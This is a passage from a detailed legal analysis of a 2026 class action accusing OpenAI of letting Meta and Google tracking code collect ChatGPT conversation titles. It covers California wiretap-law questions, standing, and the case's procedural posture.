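OpenAI could still argue that it did not mean to help anyone read users' messages. Illston held in the ConverseNow case that a company must intercept deliberately, not by "accident or mistake", which is also the federal standard. Bursor & Fisher write that OpenAI "intended to help Meta and Google learn some meaning" of users' queries, but their only evidence is its decision to install the code. If Huff applies Illston's standard to companies accused of aiding, it will matter whether OpenAI knew that the Pixel's default settings would collect conversation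 titles.

### Are Meta and Google third parties or tools?

A person who records their own call with a tape recorder hasn't let a third party listen. OpenAI could make the same argument about its tracking code. If Meta and Google only collected and stored data for OpenAI, they were its tools, and OpenAI didn't help a third party listen.

Judges disagree about how to tell a tool from an eavesdropper. Some apply the extension test, which asks what a supplier actually does with the data and treats the supplier as an extension of the website if it doesn't use the data for itself. The leading case is *Graham v. Noom* (2021). Noom used FullStory's software to replay visitors' keystrokes, clicks and scrolling on its website. The court compared the software to the tape recorder in *Rogers* because nobody alleged that FullStory used the data for itself.

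In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), a case about similar software, the judge asked instead whether the supplier was *capable* of using the data for its own purposes. He preferred this capability test for two reasons. CIPA already has a separate clause about using information, which would be largely redundant if a plaintiff had to prove use to show that someone was a third party. And in *Ribas*, the California Supreme Court did not consider what the secret listener planned to do with what she heard.

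ConverseNow's AI voice assistant takes phone orders for restaurants. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a delivery and gave her name, address and credit card number to what she thought was Domino's own automated system. She sued ConverseNow, which argued that it was only an extension of Domino's. On 11 August 2025 Illston applied the capability test and refused to dismiss the case. ConverseNow had said on its website that it learned from the millions of calls it handled, and its privacy policy allowed it to use the information to improve its products and advertisements.

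Illston's decision doesn't bind Huff, but a judge in Huff's own district chose the capability test three months later. Farley and Saladrigas describe that case, *Valencia v. Invoca*, which concerned software that analyses customers' calls to businesses. The judge found that Invoca allegedly could use the calls for its own purposes and did.

Under the capability test, Meta is almost certainly a third party. Chhabria found in the Eating Recovery Center case that Meta can use Pixel data to target a website's ads and report on its visitors, and also to improve the algorithms that decide what Meta shows people. Meta would probably count as a third party under the extension test too, at least for now, because Bursor & Fisher allege that Meta adds the data to its own advertising datasets. The firm would later have to prove that Meta did so with ChatGPT titles.

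Google's position is less clear. Google Analytics mainly produces reports for the website's owner, much as FullStory's software did, and some of its advertising features work only if the owner turns them on. If OpenAI left them off and its contract stopped Google from using the data for itself, Google might count as a tool under either test. The request to Google Ads in Couture's screenshots makes that harder to argue, though it may not have contained a title. In February 2025, a court also let a suit over a different Google product, its call-centre AI, go ahead. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that the judge was not persuaded by Google's argument that it merely supplied a tool, or by its statement that it didn't train its AI model on the calls.

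OpenAI's old promise that vendors would handle personal data only on its instructions helps OpenAI here, because it describes vendors acting as OpenAI's tools. But OpenAI would need to show that Meta and Google handled the data that way, and a promise to users doesn't prove that they did.

Courts also let plaintiffs improve their allegations on this point. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a judge first found that the plaintiffs had alleged too little to suggest that Salesforce could use customer chats for anything except serving its client. The plaintiffs then added details about how Salesforce trained its AI models on the chats, and the claim survived. Couture may have done something similar in her amended complaint.

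### Did Meta read the messages in transit?

Even a third party violates the reading clause only if it reads a message, or tries to read it or learn its contents, while the message is "in transit". The phrase made sense when an eavesdropper had to listen while two people were talking. It is much harder to apply to a website, where copying takes a fraction of a second and a computer may analyse the copy later.

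The most detailed ruling on Meta Pixel went against the plaintiff. In June 2022, Jane Doe, who had been diagnosed with anorexia, visited the website of Eating Recovery Center, which treats eating disorders. The company had installed the standard version of the Pixel, and it told visitors that their communications were "100% confidential" and that it would never share their personal information. Doe began to see Facebook ads from the company and other mental health services the same day.

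Chhabria readily found that Meta received the contents of Doe's communications, because the addresses of the pages she visited showed that she was researching anorexia and treatment. But on 17 October 2025 he ruled for the website's operator on her CIPA claim. Both sides agreed that the data went to Meta about 0.2 seconds after the website received the visitor's action. The data was also encrypted and split into packets, so Meta had to receive and reassemble it before doing anything with it. By then, Doe's message had already reached the operator.

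Doe argued that Meta was still reading messages in transit when it filtered sensitive information out of them before storage. Chhabria thought this was more like sorting mail than reading it. Doe also argued that intercepting a message in order to learn its contents later was already an attempt "to learn" them. Chhabria called this interpretation of section 631 plausible but rejected it because section 632 already deals with secret recording and would add little online if section 631 covered the same conduct. He also relied on the "rule of lenity", under which judges should choose the narrower of two reasonable interpretations of a criminal law such as CIPA.

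He reached this result "without a great deal of confidence", and admitted that it was strange for liability to depend on whether Meta received the data just before or just after the website did. Judge Breyer, also in the Northern District, had taken a similar view in April 2025 in *Torres v. Prudential*, where a company had intercepted and stored communications without trying to read them in transit. Mayer Brown (2025) saw that ruling, and the Ninth Circuit's decision for Converse three months later, as signs that judges were growing sceptical about applying old privacy laws to new technology.

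For other judges, interception at nearly the same moment has been enough. Chhabria cites two such decisions, one from the Southern District, where Couture's case is pending.

On 17 June 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín refused to dismiss a CIPA claim against Express Scripts, which runs an online pharmacy. Jonathan Lynch alleged that Meta used the Pixel to collect health-related information without his consent and learned the contents of his communications with the customer sign-in page before Express Scripts did. Bloomberg Law's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) reports that the judge found this enough to allege interception in transit.

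The two rulings don't necessarily conflict. Martínez-Olguín had to assume that Lynch's account was true, while Chhabria had evidence of what the Pixel did. Lynch also alleged that Meta received the data first, while the evidence in Doe's case was that Meta received it second. Lynch could still lose if Express Scripts shows that its Pixel worked the same way as the one on Eating Recovery Center's site.

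Couture's position is closer to Doe's. Bursor & Fisher write that OpenAI discloses queries to Meta "in real time" and that the transmission is "simultaneous". Huff might accept that for now, but judges don't have to accept a conclusion without supporting facts, and the complaint's main example suggests the transmission was not simultaneous. Meta could not have received the title about the Super Bowl before OpenAI received the question it was based on. This is a larger problem than Doe's 0.2-second delay because it comes from the order of events, not just the speed of the connection.

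Besides arguing that the title is a separate message from OpenAI to the user, Couture's lawyers could ask Huff to follow the judges who require only that the interception be nearly simultaneous. They could also point out that the reading clause covers a message that is "being sent from, or received at any place within" California, as well as one in transit. Chhabria quoted those words but analysed only transit. None of these arguments is hopeless, but under Chhabria's approach the section 631 claim would probably fail.

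### What makes a conversation confidential?

Section 632 does not require that a communication be intercepted in transit. It prohibits using "an electronic amplifying or recording device" to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. Chhabria wrote that intercepting and recording a message would seem to fall under this section, so his ruling weakens Couture's count II but gives some support to count III.

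A conversation is confidential if someone taking part has an objectively reasonable expectation that nobody is overhearing or recording it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, courts generally presume that online messages aren't confidential, because people know that they leave a written record and are easy to share. Judges have applied this presumption to emails, texts and chat messages. A ChatGPT conversation looks similar, and users can see that OpenAI saves it in their history.

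A company's own promises can overcome the presumption. In *Brown v. Google*, the judge did not apply it to people who browsed in private mode, because Google had told them that their activity would be protected. Couture could make the same argument, because OpenAI reportedly promised in its FAQ not to share chat content for marketing. A user can also know that OpenAI keeps a copy of a chat without expecting an advertising company to receive part of it.

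Whether a conversation is confidential also depends on its subject. ConverseNow argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms", but Illston let the section 632 claim go ahead because Taylor had also given her address and credit card number. In a case against Home Depot, another judge found nothing confidential about online chats over home improvement products. Couture alleges that she shared financial and medical information with ChatGPT. That may be enough to survive a motion to dismiss, especially since judges often consider confidentiality too dependent on the facts to decide that early.

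Another difficulty is whether tracking code counts as a device. Section 631 covers wiretapping by any machine, instrument or contrivance, "or in any other manner", and Bursor & Fisher rely on that phrase in case Huff decides that software isn't a machine. Section 632 has no such phrase, so the claim under it requires tracking code to count as a recording device. OpenAI could also argue that storing a title of a few words is not the same as recording the conversation it summarises.

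A more basic problem is that section 632 applies to a person who *uses* the device, and it has no aiding clause. In count III, Bursor & Fisher accuse Meta and Google of doing the recording, although OpenAI is the only defendant. The firm might argue that OpenAI used the device by putting it on its website, but its original complaint doesn't make that argument clearly. The argument is not unusual. Plaintiffs have brought section 632 claims against other website owners, and one against the cooler company Yeti survived a motion to dismiss.

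### The Flo Health verdict

A jury has already returned a verdict against Meta under Section 632, in *Frasco v. Flo Health*. Flo Health makes an app that women use to track their reproductive health. Users alleged that Flo had promised not to disclose their sensitive health information, but had passed what they entered in the app to Meta through Meta's software. They said this let the companies eavesdrop on their private communications.

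In August 2025 the jury in the Northern District found for the users, deciding that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy and that Meta had intentionally eavesdropped on or recorded their confidential communications without consent. The legislative committee later described the case as an example of the serious privacy violations that section 632 can reach.

The verdict helps Couture because it shows that a jury can treat data collection by Meta's software as eavesdropping or recording, even though no one tapped a phone. It also helps that Flo's alleged promise resembles the one in OpenAI's FAQ, and that both cases concern information people entered expecting a company to keep it private.

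But the jury found Meta liable for its own conduct, and Meta isn't a defendant in Couture's case. Flo's users all entered the same kind of intimate information, so a jury could decide for all of them at once whether it was confidential. ChatGPT's users ask about everything from bankruptcy to football, which could cause the same problem for a class action as deciding which titles count as contents.

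### Are ordinary analytics tools eavesdropping devices?

In August 2026 OpenAI argued that Couture was trying to recast widely used analytics and marketing tools as eavesdropping tools, according to MLex. Many websites use Meta Pixel and Google Analytics, and few site owners think that doing so is a crime. Chhabria wrote that using another company to analyse web traffic was "worlds different from wiretapping and eavesdropping", and doubted that legislators in 1967 meant to make it criminal.

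Business groups make a similar argument in pen register cases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to lawsuits over "ubiquitous technologies" in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in an appeal by the property data company CoStar. Its main example is the IP address, which a browser has to send for a website to work. That example doesn't help OpenAI much, because ChatGPT can work without sending Meta the title of a conversation.

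Couture's complaint contains a partial answer to OpenAI. Her lawyers stress that OpenAI chose to install the code, that the code runs without alerting users, and that Meta and Google then use the data for their own advertising. On this view, it doesn't matter how common the tools are if a company uses them to pass on private conversations.

Some judges have accepted that kind of reasoning. In *Shah v. Fandom* (2024), a pen register case over trackers on the gaming site GameSpot, the judge recognised that the lawsuit might "unsettle the basic operating rules of the Internet". She let it continue because the statute was broad and only the legislature could narrow it. Robert Tauler, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs, told Bloomberg Law in *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground* that "most judges view it favorably to plaintiffs" when they consider whether CIPA covers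 internet technologies. He has an interest in saying so, and the committee found that while federal judges in California almost always let pen register claims proceed, state trial judges mostly dismiss them.

OpenAI's argument seems stronger as a reason to read unclear words narrowly than as a separate defence. It could persuade Huff to follow Chhabria on the meaning of "in transit". It is less convincing if OpenAI knew that the tools were sending out the topics of people's conversations.

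### What SB 690 changed

In 2025, California legislators introduced SB 690, a bill that could have undermined both of Couture's CIPA claims. Troutman's *SB 690 Amended* (2026) explains that the original version would have exempted technology used for "a commercial business purpose" from sections 631 and 632 and the pen register section. The bill defined that purpose broadly enough to include much of online advertising. If the exemption had passed and applied to earlier conduct, OpenAI would have had a simple defence.

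Supporters argued that the California Consumer Privacy Act, a 2018 law that lets people opt out of the sale of their data, should govern websites instead. Opponents replied that people can't opt out of tracking they don't know about, and that the 2018 law doesn't let individuals sue over such violations. The committee thought the bill was too broad and might protect highly offensive invasions of privacy. In July 2026 the bill's author agreed to limit it to pen register claims, which the committee regarded as the main source of abusive lawsuits.

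The narrower bill passed both houses with no votes against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) reproduces, only the state's attorney general can bring pen register claims against private companies over websites and apps. The change also applies to pending claims in lawsuits filed within two years before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's summary still describes the old version with the commercial exemption.

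Couture sued within those two years, but her original complaint has no pen register claim that the new law could end. Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026) notes that the law leaves Sections 631 and 632 unchanged. Goodwin expects website tracking suits to shift to other claims rather than stop.

Couture can fairly argue that legislators chose not to exempt commercial tracking from these sections, but the argument isn't strong. The committee also said that section 631 was still difficult for courts to apply and needed further reform, so its decision to deal with pen registers first doesn't show that it approved of lawsuits like Couture's.

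In August 2026, the California Court of Appeal also considered how CIPA applies to websites, in a tentative ruling in *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court*, a suit over trackers that allegedly sent visitors' IP addresses and device information to data brokers. The court proposed to reject the plaintiff's complaint but let him revise it. Jones Day's *Legislature and Appellate Court Bring Clarity to California Invasion of Privacy Act* (2026) notes that the judges also suggested that the definition of a pen register could extend to internet communications. A final decision adopting that view would support a broad reading of the act, but it wouldn't give Huff a definition of "in transit."

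## How private are chatbot conversations, and was anyone harmed?

OpenAI says more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. That helps Couture argue that users confide in the chatbot and expect privacy, but it doesn't show what she typed. Federal judges in California have repeatedly dismissed tracking lawsuits in 2026 because the plaintiffs couldn't identify sensitive information that had reached another company. Couture's original complaint doesn't identify any such information either.

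### What people tell ChatGPT

The health figure that Couture reportedly cites in her amended complaint is accurate. It comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which also says that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare each week. These figures are worldwide and include questions about the healthcare system as well as illness. For example, up to 1.9 million messages a week concern health insurance. Some people ask on behalf of someone else. OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco who entered the symptoms of her mother in Indonesia and learned that they could indicate a stroke.

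The figure of 200 million people a month asking about money also comes from OpenAI, in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), a product announcement from 15 May, two days after Couture sued. Shopifreaks calls the source a June report, probably because OpenAI updated the page on 25 June. The figure covers budgeting, questions about investments and planning for future goals. In the same announcement, OpenAI told subscribers, "Your financial data is sensitive," and invited them to connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT.

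OpenAI has a commercial reason to make ChatGPT look popular for health and money questions, but after publishing these numbers, it can hardly tell Judge Huff that people rarely ask them. The numbers are less useful for showing how much people reveal, because the 200 million seems to include both people who ask how a pension works and people who ask whether to declare bankruptcy.

A 2025 study of ChatGPT use has a similar limit, because it sorted conversations by the kind of help people wanted, not by how private the subject was. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, reports that 28.3% of conversations were requests for guidance, 28.1% were about writing and 21.3% were searches for information. A complaint to an airline and a letter ending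 a marriage could both count as writing. The researchers also found that people were increasingly using ChatGPT for personal matters rather than work. OpenAI puts healthcare at just over 5% of messages.

In the original complaint, Bursor & Fisher relied on a much weaker source, a February 2023 estimate by the data security company Cyberhaven that the average company leaks confidential material to ChatGPT hundreds of times a week. The estimate suggests that workers type things into ChatGPT that they are supposed to keep secret, but it concerns employers' data and is about two years older than the earliest use Couture describes. It also doesn't measure whether OpenAI passed any of that material to anyone else. The lawyers then write that "the same is true of individuals", without citing any evidence.

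### What users can reasonably expect

OpenAI has told a court that ChatGPT conversations are private. The New York Times and other publishers are suing it for copyright infringement, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to give them 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) wrote that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day for "highly personal or sensitive purposes". Its examples included managing personal finances, asking about immigration status and drafting an intimate letter to a partner.

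OpenAI also argued that removing names wasn't enough to protect users. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of 650,000 unnamed people, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. That example is awkward for OpenAI now, because conversation titles sent with a Facebook ID are a more obvious risk than searches with no name attached.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. National Law Review reports that he called users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought three safeguards protected them: the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order controlling how the publishers could use the material. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein considered that case different because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. He also saw no question about whether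 OpenAI could lawfully keep the logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

OpenAI could now quote Stein against Couture, who also chose to type her questions into its website. But she didn't choose to send them to Meta. The disclosure she alleges is a much greater loss of privacy than the one Stein approved, because in her account the data went out with information identifying the user, and no court order restricted what Meta or Google could do with it.

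The brief doesn't prevent OpenAI from taking a different position in Couture's case, because courts usually hold a company to an earlier argument only if it won with that argument, and OpenAI lost. Still, the legal test is what a reasonable user would expect, and OpenAI would struggle to call an expectation unreasonable after defending it so strongly. It could argue more convincingly that its privacy policy told users what to expect.

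### Why Couture needs an injury

CIPA lets people sue without proving actual damage, but a federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. This requirement, called standing, comes from Article III of the US Constitution, so neither Congress nor California can remove it. If Couture lacks standing, Huff must dismiss the case without deciding whether OpenAI broke the law. Couture could then sue in a California state court, where Article III doesn't apply.

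Reports on OpenAI's motions mention consent and the ordinary use of analytics tools, but not standing. Huff has to consider it anyway, because federal judges must make sure they have the power to decide a case even if neither side raises the question.

An injury doesn't have to cost the plaintiff money. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court said the injury should closely resemble a harm courts have traditionally recognised. A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The court held that the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to businesses had suffered a concrete injury. The others had not, because their reports had stayed in the bureau's files.

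*TransUnion* helps Couture because she alleges that her data left OpenAI. But under the same ruling, only class members who were injured can receive damages, and it's hard to see how someone who asked ChatGPT only about football was injured.

*In re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020) is one of two important Ninth Circuit decisions on online tracking and privacy. Users alleged that Facebook followed them to other websites after they had logged out, then used their browsing histories to build profiles for advertisers. The court held that they had standing because they had described tracking that could reveal their interests and habits over a long period and that they had no real opportunity to prevent.

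Facebook argued that the users had to identify the specific sensitive information it had collected. The court rejected this argument for the privacy claims, because how a company collects data matters as well as how sensitive the data is. The decision is probably Couture's best authority for not having to reveal what she typed. Her lawyers cite it in the original complaint, but only to show that CIPA applies to the internet.

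*Popa v. Microsoft* (2025) is much less helpful to Couture. Ashley Popa visited a pet supply shop's website, which used Microsoft Clarity, the replay tool. To have standing, Popa needed a harm similar to the "highly offensive interferences or disclosures" over which people could traditionally sue. The court found that she hadn't identified anything embarrassing or otherwise private that Clarity had collected. It compared the tool to a shop assistant watching customers to see which aisles are popular.

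Huff has to follow both decisions. Couture's case is closer to *Facebook* if Meta received the titles of many conversations over many months and added them to a profile of her, and closer to *Popa* if she can't say that any of those titles was private.

### What counted as too little

Judges have applied *Popa* strictly in cases about routine technical data. In April 2026 a federal court in California held that readers suing USA Today had no standing over the collection of their IP addresses, locations and browser types, according to Inside Class Actions' *Another Court Dismisses Website Privacy Suit for Lack of Article III Standing* (2026). In *Khamooshi v. Politico LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the plaintiffs also listed their browsing activity and "device fingerprints", but the judge still found no concrete injury. Couture's claim covers more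 revealing data, because the title of a conversation can show what someone was worried about.

The food-bank case, *Timothee v. Meta*, is more worrying for Couture. Visitors to several food banks' websites alleged that Meta Pixel had sent Meta their addresses and information showing that they intended to seek food aid. Some said it had also sent details of their disabilities, financial hardship and how urgently they needed food. On 27 April 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the case but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. Inside Class Actions reports that the plaintiffs had cited no legal authority showing that this information, or the targeted ads they received, could support a traditional privacy claim or be considered highly offensive. The judge also rejected a comparison with California's law against disclosing who receives welfare.

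That result seems harsh, since many people would want to hide that they couldn't afford food. If Huff takes a similar view, a title about Couture's debts might not be enough. Describing information as medical or financial doesn't settle the question either, since Mealey's *No Standing Found in Food Bank Data Tracking Class Action; Dismissal Granted* (2026) says the plaintiffs had alleged disclosure of both kinds.

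The judge separately rejected a proposed class of everyone in the United States who had used the food banks' websites in the past year, because many of those people would not have sent any relevant information. Couture's formal class definition partly avoids this problem, but it still includes people whose conversations were trivial.

In July, Judge Noel Wise dismissed a suit by two Google users over Gemini, Google's AI model, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). The users objected that Google had turned Gemini on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, its video-calling service. Vivian Wen, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, explains that they listed financial, medical and employment information that Gemini "could have" found in their messages, but did not identify any personal data it had actually accessed or used. Wise allowed them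 to amend their complaint, according to MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026).

Couture has better evidence than the Gemini users, because her lawyers' screenshots show data leaving a browser. But unless she produces a title from her own conversations, OpenAI could argue that she, too, has described what the companies might have learned rather than what they did.

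Wise also held that the users had no standing to ask for an injunction, partly because they could turn Gemini off. Couture may have a similar difficulty because OpenAI has removed the trackers that Bekos and colleagues observed, so she might have to show a real risk that OpenAI would bring them back. Her lawyers argue that the harm continues because Meta and Google haven't destroyed her data, but neither company is a defendant.

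Two more suits failed in October. One concerned Meta Pixel on the website of California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The claims covered first names, email addresses and the identities of people who had applied for disabled parking placards, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Suit Against Meta Over Data Collection From DMV* (2026). Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit* reports that the judge said the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Meta obtained any personal or embarrassing information. An application for a disabled placard sounds personal, so the plaintiffs may have lacked proof about their own data.

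In the other suit, visitors to the cryptocurrency site Crypto.com sued its operator, alleging that other companies had tracked their browsing even though they had rejected cookies. A judge dismissed the case "for now" because the information wasn't sensitive enough to cause a concrete injury, according to Law360's *Crypto.com Beats Website Users' Tracking Suit, For Now*. This limits how much LeakyLM's finding about rejected cookies could help Couture, because a harmless title isn't private just because the user refused cookies.

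The closest parallel to a typed ChatGPT query is a search on TalentBridge, a job search site. A man alleged that the site had passed on searches similar to "felony-friendly jobs near Los Angeles" and "jobs no background check", although he had clicked "Reject All". On 28 May 2026 Judge Anne Hwang dismissed his CIPA claim under section 631(a) and didn't let him amend it. Glaser Weil's *No Identity, No Injury* reports that she found the searches generic, since a teacher or researcher could have entered the same words, and saw nothing linking them to him.

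Couture's lawyers can answer the point about identity, because they allege that Meta received the title with a Facebook ID. The other half of Hwang's reasoning is harder to answer, because knowing who typed a question doesn't show why they asked it. A question about an illness could come from a patient, a relative or a student.

Most of the detailed accounts of these rulings come from law firms that defend companies, and one of them, Glaser Weil, represented TalentBridge. The firms' choice of cases may make standing look like a bigger obstacle than it is. Some plaintiffs, including the Flo Health users, have got much further. But even a medical setting doesn't guarantee standing. In April 2026 a federal judge in Missouri found no concrete injury in a suit over Google's tracking technology in Oracle Health's patient portals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Health Defeats Patients' Suit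 Over Google Data Sharing* (2026).

### Does Couture have to say what she typed?

Couture probably has to give more detail than she did in the original complaint, but she probably doesn't have to quote whole conversations. "Health, finances, and other private information" could describe what almost any ChatGPT user discusses. She could say, for example, that she asked about treatment for a particular illness while logged in to Facebook, and that ChatGPT gave the conversation a title naming the illness. Her chat history may contain the titles she needs, and her amended complaint may already include some.

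Some of the table's examples are invented. They show how much could depend on the title and on whether Meta also received the user's Facebook ID.

| Title sent to Meta | With a Facebook ID? | Likely to be a concrete injury? |
|---|---|---|
| "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" (from the complaint) | Yes | No, because the topic isn't private |
| "Jobs Without Background Checks" (invented) | No | No, if Huff follows the TalentBridge ruling |
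| "Jobs Without Background Checks" (invented) | Yes | Uncertain, because Meta could tell who asked but not why |
| "Living With Bipolar Disorder" (invented) | No | Doubtful, unless Meta could identify the user in another way |
| "Living With Bipolar Disorder" (invented) | Yes | Probably, especially if Couture says the question was about herself |

The last example is much closer to the disclosures people could traditionally sue over. In the Blue Shield case, Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted that disclosing identifiable medical information could be highly offensive. The case against Google may be harder to make than the one against Meta, because the screenshots may show the title and the Google account cookie in separate requests.

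Couture can argue that she shouldn't have to reveal her medical history to sue OpenAI for sharing it. The *Facebook* users didn't have to identify particular web pages, and someone's questions to a chatbot may reveal more than their browsing history does. For now, Huff must also accept that Couture asked about her health and that Meta and Google intercepted her communications.

OpenAI can reply that a plaintiff must describe her own injury, and that only Couture knows what she asked. She doesn't need OpenAI's records to say what her questions were about. If she is worried about privacy, she can ask Huff to let her file the details under seal, so that the public can't read them.

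OpenAI's reply seems stronger, at least against the original complaint. The *Facebook* plaintiffs described one company following them across many websites, while Couture's only example is a title about football. *Popa* is also the more recent decision, and it rested on the plaintiff's failure to identify anything private. Couture should be able to fix this easily if she did ask about something sensitive, because one specific title from her own account would help her standing more than OpenAI's figures about millions of other people.

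### Was the alleged intrusion highly offensive?

Sensitivity matters again in count IV. To prove intrusion upon seclusion, Couture must show that OpenAI intentionally intruded, in a highly offensive way, on something she could reasonably expect to be private. The claim under California's constitution requires a protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and an invasion serious enough to be an "egregious breach" of social norms. Judges often consider the two claims together because their tests overlap so much.

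Judges decide how offensive an intrusion is by looking at the likely harm, the setting and the company's motives, as well as the information involved. Bursor & Fisher say little about harm. They say Meta can put ChatGPT users into groups that other advertisers target in connection with "conditions" the users asked about, but they don't say that Couture ever saw such an ad.

*Folgelstrom v. Lamps Plus* (2011) gives some support to OpenAI's argument that its tracking tools are ordinary. A lamp retailer had asked customers for their postcodes, used them to find the customers' home addresses, and sent them advertising. A California appeals court called this "routine commercial behavior" and rejected the privacy claim. Measuring whether an ad brought someone to ChatGPT sounds just as routine, but sending Meta the name of an illness that the person then asked about does not.

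OpenAI may also not have intruded at all, because users gave it their queries, and intrusion upon seclusion is mainly about how someone obtains private information, not whom they pass it to. Bursor & Fisher might answer that OpenAI helped Meta and Google to intrude. The constitutional claim fits the allegations better, because the California Supreme Court has said that the state constitutional right to privacy protects people against the "dissemination or misuse" of sensitive and confidential information. The lawyers use nearly the same words in the original complaint.

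If Couture can establish standing, count IV might survive the motion to dismiss. In the *Facebook* case, the Ninth Circuit declined to decide at that stage whether the tracking was highly offensive, because the answer depended partly on facts and on public policy. It also considered whether Facebook had led users to believe it wouldn't track them after they logged out. Couture could make a similar argument from OpenAI's FAQ.

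## How far has the case got, and what is at stake?

By 5 December 2026, nobody had reported a ruling on any of these arguments. The last confirmed step is OpenAI's second motion to dismiss, filed on 19 August. Shopifreaks reported that month that Judge Huff had tentatively set a hearing for 2 November, but nobody has reported whether it took place. It may not have, because judges in the Southern District can cancel a hearing and decide a motion from the written arguments. Huff may also have ruled without any reporter noticing, since the case gets little coverage outside the trade press.

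| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Couture files her complaint |
| 16 July | OpenAI files its first motion to dismiss |
| Probably early August | Couture files an amended complaint |
| 19 August | OpenAI moves to dismiss the amended complaint |
| 2 November | Tentative hearing date |

OpenAI must have filed the first motion on Thursday 16 July. MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026) gives only the day of the week, but Drecksler wrote about the motion on 18 July. He reported that OpenAI wanted a hearing on 5 October.

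### What the amendment changed

Federal rules let a plaintiff amend her complaint once without permission, within 21 days of a motion to dismiss. That gave Couture until 6 August. A defendant then normally has 14 days to respond, so OpenAI's motion of 19 August is consistent with her having filed an amended complaint in the first week of the month.

The amended complaint replaced the original, which OpenAI's first motion had challenged. Huff therefore didn't have to decide that motion, and OpenAI had to file another. Couture had the advantage of seeing OpenAI's main defence before she rewrote her complaint. But she has used the one amendment she could make without anyone's consent, so to change the complaint again she needs either OpenAI's agreement or Huff's permission.

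### What Huff could decide

Huff can grant the motion, deny it, or grant it for only some of the counts. A split ruling seems quite possible, because only some of OpenAI's potential defences apply to every claim. Consent could defeat all four counts, but the reasoning in the Blue Shield case threatens only the federal wiretap claim, and the timing problem mainly affects the section 631 claim.

The federal claim is the only one that offers fixed damages to users outside California, so losing it would shrink the case by more than its share of the counts. A user in Ohio would have only count IV, and would need to prove an actual loss or persuade a jury to put a dollar value on the invasion of privacy.

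If Huff dismisses any of the claims, she must also decide whether Couture may amend the complaint. Judges in the Ninth Circuit usually allow this unless no new facts could save the claim, though they have more freedom to refuse a plaintiff who has already amended. The Gemini plaintiffs got permission to amend in July. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that in June the judge ended a trade secret suit by xAI, Elon Musk's company, without allowing another amendment, because xAI had already amended once and still hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets.

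Couture has also amended her complaint once, but that was before Huff had told her what was missing. Huff would therefore probably let her fix a factual gap, such as the lack of a sensitive title from her own account. If Huff accepts the legal argument that nobody can sue a company merely for procuring an interception, however, adding facts about how OpenAI helped Meta won't solve the problem.

One recent ruling is encouraging for Couture. In November, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a state wiretap claim against a laser hair removal chain that had allegedly shared customers' health information with Google. Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit* reports that the judge found it plausible that a customer's communications had been read in transit. Couture's own section 631 claim is weakest on that point, but the ruling doesn't solve her problem with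 titles that ChatGPT writes after the query.

### If the case continues

If any claim survives, OpenAI will have to file an answer that admits or denies each allegation, normally within 14 days. Under the Southern District's rules, the parties must then meet within 45 days of the answer to discuss settlement and the strengths and weaknesses of the case with the magistrate judge, a junior judge who also supervises discovery.

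Discovery would give Couture's lawyers their first chance to see how OpenAI configured the trackers. They would use that evidence to ask for class certification, and either side could ask the Ninth Circuit to review the certification decision immediately. OpenAI could also ask for summary judgment, which the Eating Recovery Center won in its own case. In summary judgment, a judge decides a claim without a trial because the evidence leaves no real factual dispute.

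Such cases rarely go to trial, and those that do take years to get there. The users who sued Flo Health waited about four and a half years for a verdict, and the plaintiffs in *Rodriguez v. Google*, another privacy class action, waited about five. At that pace, a jury would hear Couture's case in late 2030 or 2031.

### Would arbitration end the class action?

OpenAI might also be able to avoid the class action by invoking its terms of use, which require American customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The terms include a class-action waiver, under which customers can bring claims only for themselves. New users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account.

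If Huff enforced those terms, Couture would have to pursue her own claim in private arbitration, and the class would lose its only representative. California law wouldn't preserve the class action, because the US Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that states can't refuse to enforce an arbitration agreement just because it rules out class proceedings. An arbitrator could still award Couture statutory damages of $5,000 or $10,000, but OpenAI would risk far less than if it had to pay that amount to each of a million people.

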